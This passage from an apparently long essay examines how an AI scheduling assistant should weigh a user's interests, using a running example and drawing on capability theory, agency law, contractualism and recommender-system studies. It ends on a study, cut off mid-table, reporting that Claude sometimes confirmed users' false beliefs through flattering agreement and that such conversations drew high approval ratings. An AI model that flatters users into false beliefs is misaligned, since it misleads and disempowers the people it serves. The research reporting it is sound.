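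The results are encouraging, but they come from competitive programming problems. The untrained model's suggestions were also about twice as long, so some people may have preferred the trained model's suggestions because they were shorter. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that act for people whenever the person's next action is predictable. That would suit routine bookings, but Dana's promise to her father is also predictable, and she may want to tell him herself that she is coming.

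### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases its user's control may reduce someone else's, even if it doesn't know that the other person exists. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager whose scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few meeting rooms and the best times, so that the rest of the team can hardly arrange their own work.

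Yang and colleagues studied this in a simulated five-by-five grid, where an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued its own goals. They generated 400 layouts and trained two kinds of assistant: one to increase the user's empowerment, and one to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence over its future than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

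Assistants that empowered the user disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96% of layouts. The 96% came from assistants that could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three turns. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. In other layouts, the assistant did harm by leaving the bystander trapped in a corner where the user never needed to go.

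The exact percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant, which sometimes frees a trapped bystander by luck, and they are weak evidence of how often real scheduling assistants cause harm. But the experiment shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's control without anyone intending it. In Dana's case the bystander is her father, who can do nothing to get back his time with her once the assistant has filled Thursday.

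When Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase the user's and the bystander's empowerment equally, the bystander did better in 52% of the layouts where it had previously lost out, and no worse in the others. But the user achieved less, and they don't claim that equal weights are right. London and Heidari also leave open whose interests should come first when an assistant can't serve everyone. The capability view therefore needs some principle of fairness before an assistant can use it to weigh Dana's father's interests against her client's.

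### Who chooses the capabilities?

Without a list of capabilities, an assistant cannot tell an important opportunity from a trivial one. But whoever writes the list imposes some idea of a good life on everyone else. Sen and Nussbaum disagree about whether there should be a fixed list.

Sen named many important capabilities but refused to draw up a definitive list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he argued that the right list and its weights depend on the purpose, and that the people affected should settle them through public discussion, which may also change their minds. A theorist who fixed the list in advance would preempt that discussion. For an assistant, this means asking Dana about her week and consulting the public about defaults that affect millions of users.

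Nussbaum replied that talk of freedom is too vague without a list. Some freedoms are trivial, and others, such as the freedom to pollute, are harmful. A society that won't name the essential ones may leave them unprotected, and the people with the least power are the least likely to be heard in public discussion. She kept her list general so that each country could fill in the details, and she left it open to revision.

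London and Heidari combine the two approaches by using Nussbaum's list only for the basic minimum and letting each person's own values decide anything above it. This suits an assistant well, since a company can refuse to let its product wreck people's health or isolate them completely, and still leave them to decide how often to see their friends. But someone has to say where the minimum lies, and Ratti and Graves note that Nussbaum's threshold is unclear. One missed dinner clearly doesn't put Dana below it, but nobody has said how many would.

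### Giving up a capability freely

Suppose Dana is free to take evenings off but prefers to work. Nussbaum argues that adults are entitled to capabilities, and that each person decides whether to use them. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she says that someone with opportunities for play may still choose the life of a workaholic, which is very different from having no choice about the hours. She allows exceptions for children, who may have to go to school whether they like it or not, and for adults' health and safety, which governments may sometimes protect directly because people need them to keep their other capabilities.

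Sen can say that Dana is exercising her agency even if her wellbeing suffers. He would record both facts and want to know how real her alternatives were, but he has no fixed list of capabilities for judging when she has given up too much. London and Heidari agree with Nussbaum that respect for a person's life plan counts against making her take time off if she finds fulfilment in her job and could work less.

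Both answers are easier to accept when the person can change her mind. If Dana skips one dinner, she gives up a functioning but keeps the capability. If she works every Tuesday for a year and her friend finds other company, she may lose the capability too. In January, the assistant can't tell whether January Dana or December Dana has the better values, but it can point out that a month of working Tuesdays is easier to reverse than a year, and suggest trying a month first.

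If she has thought about it and wants the whole year, the assistant should book it. It should also book the Thursday call if she still wants it after reading the reminder about her father. It can then look for another way to keep her promise, such as a visit on Thursday afternoon, if the hospital and her father agree.

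## The view that the assistant's role settles which interests count

A human assistant wouldn't need a theory of welfare to know that he should book Dana's calls, keep her messages private and remind her about the hospital, because those things are part of the job. On the role view, an AI assistant should likewise follow the standards of a good assistant, and those standards settle which of Dana's interests it may weigh. Someone who plans her week may consider her sleep, for example, whereas her tax adviser should stick to her taxes. The view is therefore mainly about which interests an assistant may consider, rather than which interests are really Dana's.

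Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make the fullest argument for this view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences don't capture everything an assistant needs to know, even about one person, and that it should instead follow standards that suit its social role. They also argue that the people with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

### From preferences to roles

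A preference is only a ranking. Dana's record shows that she puts Tuesday dinner with a friend above work, but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept, unlike thick concepts such as honesty, health and beauty, which both describe and evaluate. Her reasons matter when her circumstances change. If her friend moves to another city, an assistant that knows only the ranking can't tell what to do with Tuesdays. If she valued the friendship, it could suggest a weekly phone call, but if she mostly valued the break from work, it should keep the evening clear.

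The usual mathematics also handles promises badly. Many AI systems score a course of events by adding up a reward for each moment:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

As in an assistance game, s is the state of the world and a is someone's action. On Thursday evening, the client, the hospital and the blank calendar may be the same whether or not Dana promised last week to be there. The sum can reflect a broken promise only if the designers include the promise in their description of the present state.

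Some values can't be put on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to call either option better, but they needn't be equally good. Suppose Dana feels this way about a bigger business and closer friendships. If she valued the two equally, an extra $20 a month from the business would make her prefer it, but it doesn't. No pair of numbers can represent her view, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite studies that found such gaps in people's preferences. They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

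Preferences also change, and they depend on other people. An assistant can allow for what Dana would learn from more information, but this won't help it choose between what she wants in January and what she wants in December. Some of her preferences may come from social norms that work against her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant needs a standard of conduct for these cases, and they look for one in the ideal of a good assistant:

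- It doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, and it is wary of carrying a preference over from one setting to another.
- When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is better.
- It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets them develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people's values too. It might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse to do the harm itself.

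They add that developers already train models to meet standards like these, though the developers describe the process as learning human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they rate higher. The raters usually judge how well the model does a job, such as which reply follows the instructions better or is less harmful, rather than which reply they would enjoy.

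### Which steps carry the conclusion

Because preferences leave out a person's reasons, an assistant should learn Dana's reasons as well as her rankings. But it could do that and still aim only at what she values, so this doesn't show that the assistant's role should settle which interests count. The problem with promises doesn't show it either, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list richer mathematical methods that can represent preferences about a whole sequence of events.

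Incommensurable values and changing preferences give this view stronger support. If Dana's ranking has a real gap, no further information about her will fill it, but the assistant still has to act. A role can supply a rule for what to do when there is no answer, such as laying out the options and leaving the choice to her.

A theory of welfare or of morality could also settle which interests count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using general morality mainly on practical grounds. Nobody knows how to build a system that does whatever it morally ought to do, or whatever humanity would endorse on reflection, but people have a fair idea of what good assistance looks like. That is a reason to start with roles, but it doesn't show that roles ultimately determine the right answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad review and research agenda, not as a decisive argument for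 any one thesis.

The claim that the people affected should agree on the standards needs separate support. The main alternative is to add up everyone's preferences. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every person's preferences and the planner's fit the axioms of expected utility theory, and the planner prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

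U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Preferential gaps matter a good deal here because someone who has them has no single utility function to put into the sum. Even without gaps, a count of preferences can miss people's claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine developers asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but their enjoyment doesn't answer the copyright holders' objection, so it may be better to give the copyright holders a veto. This is a good argument against letting a majority's tastes decide, though a utilitarian could also accept the veto if it led to better results overall.

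### How people already act for others

Lawyers, carers and helpful neighbours all have to decide which of another person's interests to serve, and the law gives them different standards. American agency law covers people who act for someone else by agreement. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of the law that courts often cite, calls these people agents and the people they act for principals. An agent must be loyal to the principal in everything connected with the job, stay within the authority the principal has given, and follow the principal's lawful instructions.

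Under Section 2.02, that authority covers what the principal's words or conduct express or imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, he can rely on that meaning. Otherwise he must interpret her as a reasonable person in his position would, taking into account the context, his duty to her, and any circumstances he has notice of.

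Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of someone hired to drive a package across the country. He may buy petrol at the principal's expense, because he can't deliver the package without it, but he can't sell a house on the principal's behalf. In a 2018 case, a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in his client's hospital admission form. The court held that he had no authority to do so. Although he was her trusted adviser, his job didn't cover her right to sue a hospital.

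English law has another standard for people who can't decide for themselves. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone must assume that a person can make her own decisions unless someone shows that she can't, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show this. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. Whoever then decides for her must act in her best interests.

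Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists steps for deciding what is in a person's best interests, rather than defining the term. The decision-maker must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, involve them as far as possible, and take into account their past and present wishes, their values and anything else they would be likely to consider. Where practicable and appropriate, the decision-maker must also consult the people who care for them. The government's explanatory notes to the Act call this an objective test in which no factor has automatic priority. They contrast it with substituted judgment, where the decision-maker tries to choose as the person would have chosen. But they mention that people often consider emotional bonds and family obligations when deciding where to live or how to spend their money, so best interests in this sense covers much more than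 health and comfort.

Sometimes nobody has asked for help. Suppose a man steps in to stop a leak in his neighbour's house while she is on holiday. Under section 677 of the German Civil Code, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, he must act as her interests require, taking account of her real or presumed will. He has to tell her as soon as appropriate and wait for her decision, unless waiting is dangerous. If he should have realised that she wouldn't want his help, section 678 makes him liable for any resulting damage, even if he did the work carefully.

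Section 679 lets the neighbour disregard her objection if she would otherwise fail to perform a duty of public interest in time, which might include making a collapsing wall safe, or fail to provide support she owes someone by statute. German law therefore gives some duties to others more weight than the wishes of the person who owes them, but it doesn't let a neighbour enforce all her promises.

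Section 665 of the Code also covers someone who does have instructions. He may depart from them if he can assume that the principal would approve if she knew the facts, but he must tell her first and wait for her answer unless delay is dangerous. This turns the informed-preference view into a practical procedure, in which his estimate of what she would want is normally a reason to contact her rather than to act alone.

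### Dana's week under two standards

An AI assistant isn't a party to any of these arrangements in the ordinary sense. The American definition of agency, for example, requires the agent to consent, and it isn't clear that a program can. Designers can still borrow the standards. The table applies the agent's standard and the best-interests standard to the hard version of Dana's case. She plainly has capacity, so nobody could lawfully apply the best-interests standard to her, but the comparison shows how much the role affects which interests count.

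| | Agent, section 2.02 | Best interests, section 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request for six calls | Defines the job | Is one of the wishes to consider |
| The promise to her father | Suggests that she didn't mean to include Thursday in her "free evenings" | Is evidence of her values and family obligations |
| People to consult | Dana | Dana and, where appropriate, people who care for her |
| She can't answer in time | Keep Thursday free | Probably keep Thursday free, after weighing everything relevant |
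| She reads the reminder and still wants the call | Book it | May refuse |

In the easy version, both standards lead to calls on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. In the hard version, the agent's standard protects the hospital visit because the assistant can read Dana's messages and so should know about the promise. If it could see only her calendar, it could reasonably assume Thursday is free and book the call then. The same standard would let it spread the calls over three evenings to give her some rest, because it has to choose among the slots anyway and should choose for her benefit.

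The two standards differ once Dana has decided what she wants. An agent has to follow her lawful instruction, but someone deciding in her best interests would weigh it against everything else. That person might also ask for her father's opinion, which would be considerate if she had dementia but intrusive if she were just busy.

Tiredness alone wouldn't normally move Dana from one standard to the other. If she insists on the call at midnight, exhausted, she can still understand what she is giving up and say what she wants. English law would therefore be less likely to set aside her decision than Harsanyi, who counted only preferences formed in a good state of mind. The German exception for certain duties wouldn't justify keeping Thursday free against her will either, because her promise to sit with her father isn't a statutory duty of support and the public has no obvious interest in it.

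Personal agents that look for ways to help without being asked are closer to the neighbour than to the hired agent. The German rules suggest that such an agent should tell Dana about the Thursday clash and wait for her reply, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

### Who defines the job?

Courts worked out these roles over many years, but a general AI assistant has no comparable history. In one day Dana's assistant might book her calls, help her with a contract and talk to her about her father's illness. A secretary, a lawyer and a friend are held to different standards for how much of her life they should take an interest in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that they can't define the assistant's role, and say that society will have to decide it collectively. They also expect different AI systems to follow different standards, so the rules for a scheduling tool needn't suit a companion.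 Company rulebooks are the nearest thing to a job description so far, but they are written by the companies rather than by society as a whole.

A written role would still leave a lot undecided. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine how to apply them. He cites findings that the principles conflict or don't favour either reply in a substantial part of the data people label to train models. For instance, a good assistant respects its user's choices and other people's values, but these principles conflict when Dana is about to let her father down. Razeghi also warns that some of a model's judgments appear only in its replies once people are using it, so an audit based on other texts can miss them. A company might test its assistant on thousands of ordinary bookings and still not know how it handles a hospital visit.

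Existing roles can also be unjust. A company might build its idea of a good assistant from the habits of past users, among whom daughters cancelled work for hospital visits more often than sons did. Its product might then keep Thursday free for Dana to visit the hospital but book a work call that day for her brother. The product would have learned the existing role accurately, and it would make an unfair arrangement harder to change.

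Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this danger and describe many social norms as oppressive. They want standards that people could agree on, not whatever people currently expect. They also warn that if most raters overlook some form of discrimination, a model trained on their judgments will almost certainly do harm. To prevent this, developers could choose raters from the groups most affected, or in serious disagreements give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. These remedies are sensible, but they imply that a role gets its authority from the agreement behind it rather than from the fact that it exists.

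That agreement may in turn depend on a theory of welfare. To decide whether someone has a good reason to reject a standard, we need to know what they would lose under it. Dana's father might reject a rule that lets assistants book over promises, because he could end up alone with bad news. The client might reject the opposite rule because he would have to wait a week. Anyone who finds the father's complaint more serious is relying on some view about what matters in a person's life. Designers who borrow a role from the law also rely on such a view. Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman (2023) proposed building AI systems with the duties of a fiduciary, a trusted agent who owes someone loyalty and care. Their method requires designers to assess the best interests of the people the system serves before making it loyal to those interests.

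One reply is that people can accept the same rule for different reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that someone could defend the copyright holders' veto as a matter of mutual respect, or as a policy everyone would prefer once they understood its costs and benefits. Similarly, a hedonist and someone who believes in objective goods could both want assistants to remind people about hospital visits. This reply works when the theories agree about who loses more. The role view can therefore do without a complete theory of welfare, but it probably still needs some shared idea of what counts as a serious loss, like the one Scanlon had in mind when he wrote about urgency.

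### The fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, start from the people an AI system affects. They criticise two popular proposals, that AI should align with the user's intentions and that it should align with the ideal of being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings and deal with several parties at once. They also think people defend these proposals with the wrong kind of reason, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it influences, including people with different beliefs about what is valuable.

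The hard version of Dana's case illustrates both complaints. Her intentions don't settle what to do about Thursday, and even if she had clearly intended to take the call, that alone wouldn't give her father a reason to accept what the assistant did.

Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems follow principles that result from fair processes. They argue that such principles can be justified publicly, vary with the context, and cover cases that the other targets leave open. They also say their account reveals overlooked ways for a system to be misaligned. One such way might be for an assistant to do exactly what its user intends while following principles that nobody could justify to the people around her.

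It isn't obvious which processes are fair. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes between deriving principles from moral theory, which leaves the decision to experts, and asking everyone affected. Current methods may be inadequate either way. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training on a written constitution in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They concluded that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives a model's controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy.

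An assistant also can't hold a public debate before each booking. One response is resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI system estimates what the people affected would agree to, and uses shortcuts when a full estimate would require too many resources. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation, which could both identify principles and help a system apply them efficiently. Their proposal fits well with that of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Franklin co-wrote, since a fair process could decide what an assistant's role should be.

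Dana, her father and her client could probably all accept a rule that an assistant shouldn't make its user break a promise without her knowledge. Each of them relies on other people's promises, and a reminder takes very little effort. They would be less likely to accept a rule that let the assistant hold Dana to a promise she had decided to break. Most people are both users and relatives of users, and few would want software to enforce everything they had told their families. So if Dana still wants the Thursday call, the assistant books it. If she then asks it to tell her father that she is ill, it should refuse, because he could reasonably object to any rule that allowed the lie.

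## Do people's choices and ratings show what is good for them? Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots

After a year of working for Dana, an assistant would have records of thousands of her choices and of any ratings she gave its work. Evidence that such records are a poor guide to what benefits people would most weaken the view that an assistant should learn what its user wants from what she does. In an assistance game, an assistant that misunderstands how people choose will draw wrong conclusions about what they care about, and it will grow more confident in those conclusions the longer it watches.

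If choices and ratings are poor evidence of what is good for people, the welfare view would be weaker too, because companies usually check whether a model helps people by asking them to rate single replies. A person scrolling through videos at midnight may meet none of Hausman's conditions for treating preferences as good evidence of welfare. The informed-preference view could gain support if people, on reflection, want something better than what they click on.

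Evidence that people's choices can be bad for them least weakens a defense of preferences based on Dana's authority, because she has the right to decide about Thursday even if she decides badly. But her authority covers her decisions, and it isn't obvious that lingering over a video for ten seconds is a decision.

### How a recommender turns behaviour into a ranking

Most of the evidence comes from recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and videos people see on social media. A typical one works like this:

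1. It gathers posts the user might see, including recent ones from accounts she follows.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely she is to respond in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of response, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.
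3. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest scores first.
4. It records what she does and uses this to improve its predictions.

The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27. If Dana has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, the photo scores 0.1 + 0.027, or 0.127. If she has a 2% chance of liking an infuriating post about politics and a 1% chance of replying, that post scores 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.29. The political post ranks higher, although she is five times as likely to like the photo.

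### Why longer sessions can mean less benefit

A company might choose such weights to sell more advertising. But *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a company that cared only about its users could make the same mistake. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

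Their model divides the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. She looks at one item after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to her reflective part, while she still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that her reflective part still has a use for another.
- p is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive part, so that she goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

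Her reflective part can stop the session only when the latest item hasn't hooked her. While she still wants more, she looks at 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After she has had enough, she looks at another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. So on average:

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective part also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects a benefit. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the company makes its content increasingly moreish.

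| Moreishness (p) | Average items per session | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer as the benefit shrinks. At 0.9, she would look at 14 items and end up 4 worse off than if she had stayed away, so she doesn't visit. The company sees its figures improve until she suddenly quits, and it may not know why.

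Suppose instead that the company had left p at 0 and raised q to 0.875 by finding content that stays interesting for longer. Sessions would again average eight items, but the benefit would be 8 instead of 2. The company can't tell from session lengths which of these products it has built.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because more gripping content may also be better. If the content's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 2 + p, the benefit climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls. Sessions are still longest at a p of around 0.9, where hardly any benefit is left.

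The model assumes that the reflective part knows what is good for the person and the impulsive part doesn't. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would object that this treats the person as an inner rational chooser whose decisions are distorted by faulty psychology. The model also assumes that the user predicts her own sessions correctly on average. If she does, opening the app is good evidence that she benefits from it, even though staying on it is not. Experiments can test whether people predict their own use this accurately.

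### What people say they want to see

Milli and colleagues checked whether Twitter's ranking showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each person, the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see others like it.

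Users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. They made readers feel angrier, but also slightly happier.

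Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry than Twitter's own. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side, and it contained about as many attacks on that side as Twitter's feed did. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a larger selection might have included politer tweets from the other side.

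To find the source of the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). For the posts that X's ranking promoted from those same accounts, the correlation was −0.15.

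Some kinds of engagement match people's values much better than others. For likes and reposts, the correlations ran from 0.22 to 0.41, depending on the person's party. For replies they were −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. If so, a ranking that gives replies heavy weight will show people more of what they argue with. Epstein and colleagues haven't shown that the weight on replies causes the mismatch, and their engagement data came from only 149 people. When they repeated the study, the ranking again ran against Democrats' values but matched Republicans' very slightly.

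How well behaviour reveals what people value depends partly on how considered it is. Following an account is a more considered choice than snapping at a stranger usually is. Likewise, an assistant might learn more about what Dana values from the friend she keeps inviting to dinner than from the client whose messages she answers fastest.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one recommender for what people want and another for what they would like to want. First, 898 people looked at 52 posts of news articles and said how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both answers from a person's reactions to other posts.

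They then recommended an article to each of 6,488 new participants, chosen by actual preferences, by ideal preferences, or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two preference-based systems would have recommended different articles. For example, the actual-preference system was more likely to suggest an article about a celebrity paternity scandal, and the ideal-preference system was more likely to suggest one with personal finance tips. Everyone read the recommended article in the end, whether or not they had chosen to. Apart from the first row, the table gives average answers on a seven-point scale.

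| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People clicked on and enjoyed one system's articles more, but judged that the other's benefited them more. A hedonist could reasonably prefer the first system, at least for the few minutes people spent reading. The paper's title claims more than the experiment can show, because Khambatta and colleagues measured whether people felt better off straight after reading one article. They did not check whether the finance tips improved anyone's finances, and some people may have felt they ought to say the sensible article had done them good.

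An ideal preference in this sense is also not fully informed. Participants said what they would like to want after seeing only a post about the article, so they could be wrong about what the article said.

### Six months with a different feed

Experiments on live feeds last longer, and their results are harder to summarise. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings at once on Facebook, Reddit and X. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that either changed their feeds or left them alone. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and demoted insults. Another added news from reliable sources, and a third replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

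Across the five rankings combined, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People's ratings of their recent experiences on social media fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. Hostility between supporters of the two parties also fell slightly. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing.

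A manager at X would therefore keep the new rankings if judging them by time spent, but might not if judging them by users' ratings. The ratings covered all three platforms, so they don't show that people spent longer on X while liking it less. The wellbeing result is also weak evidence, because the extension worked only on computers and people mostly use social media on their phones.

Giving people less of what they dislike needn't reduce engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tiziano Piccardi and others moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X. The participants liked and shared posts as much as before.

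### Using more than one wants to

Kleinberg's potato chip example suggests measuring the problem by letting people restrict their own access. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that tracked the phone use of about 2,000 American adults with an app. The researchers let some participants set optional daily time limits for social media and other apps. The limits took effect the next day, and the phone blocked each app once its time was up. Of the participants given this feature, 89% used it. Over 12 weeks, the group given the feature reduced their app use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

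Other participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used social media 12 minutes a day less than people who never received them, so part of their earlier use had been habit. Someone who infers preferences from behaviour alone may therefore mistake a habit the product created for a lasting preference, much as in Parfit's case of the addictive drug.

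Allcott and colleagues combine these results in an economic model and estimate that people would use social media 31% less if they had no trouble with self-control. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. A long session is therefore more likely to reflect a self-control problem in the second group than in the first, but a recommender that only has data on sessions will treat both groups the same.

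The estimate has weaknesses. The researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements. They also guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the limits more effective. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short videos, which may be harder to stop watching.

The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), also reports that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. This weakens the argument that opening an app is reliable evidence of benefit, because the user in Kleinberg's model opens it only after correctly predicting how long she will stay.

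But people can overuse something that is good for them on the whole. Paying people to cut back raised their overall wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, but did not significantly change their happiness or life satisfaction. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to the same people.

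### When nobody wants to leave alone

Those estimates of what a platform is worth come from asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this is the wrong comparison for a product that makes life worse for people who don't use it. A student may stay on TikTok only because her friends are there and she would miss out if she left. She could then be worse off than if TikTok didn't exist, even if she has no trouble with self-control.

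They tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks, and then how much if all the other participants at the same university did so too. Finally, they measured whether students would need payment to accept a plan to deactivate everyone's accounts, including their own, or would pay to make it happen.

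| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when the others are leaving too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would give up for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

By this last measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off without the platform. The same method gave a large positive value for navigation apps, which hardly affect people who don't use them, so the TikTok and Instagram results don't seem to come from the questions themselves. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about both platforms.

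The answers about everyone leaving deserve some caution. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if two thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants put the chance of that at about 45%. College students may also feel left out more keenly than other people.

If the results hold, even a perfectly considered choice can't always show what is good for the person making it. Dana may take evening calls because her competitors do, and wish that none of them did. Her assistant could correctly conclude that she prefers evening work to losing clients, but not that evening work is good for her. The assistant acts only for Dana, so it can't do much about her competitors. A company whose product schedules calls for millions of people has more influence, because its default hours could make evening work more or less normal.

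### Approval of chatbot conversations

Chatbots learn from approval more directly than social media feeds do, often through a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would rate highest. Claude users can also give a thumbs up or thumbs down. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with signs that a conversation might leave someone less able to run their own life.

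On their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so they mostly looked for conversations with the potential to cause one of these problems:

- Reality distortion potential means that Claude might leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is spying on her. It usually did this through flattering agreement rather than by inventing facts.
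- Value judgment distortion potential means that she lets Claude decide what is right or what someone is like, perhaps by asking for a verdict on her partner and accepting it.
- Action distortion potential means that she hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her values. Some users had Claude write every message to a person they were dating.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. The rates depended heavily on the subject, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

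The researchers also searched for signs that the harm had happened. Some users had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of the December conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They found no sign of actual value judgment distortion, but they could detect it only if a user mentioned it in the same conversation.

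To study approval, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
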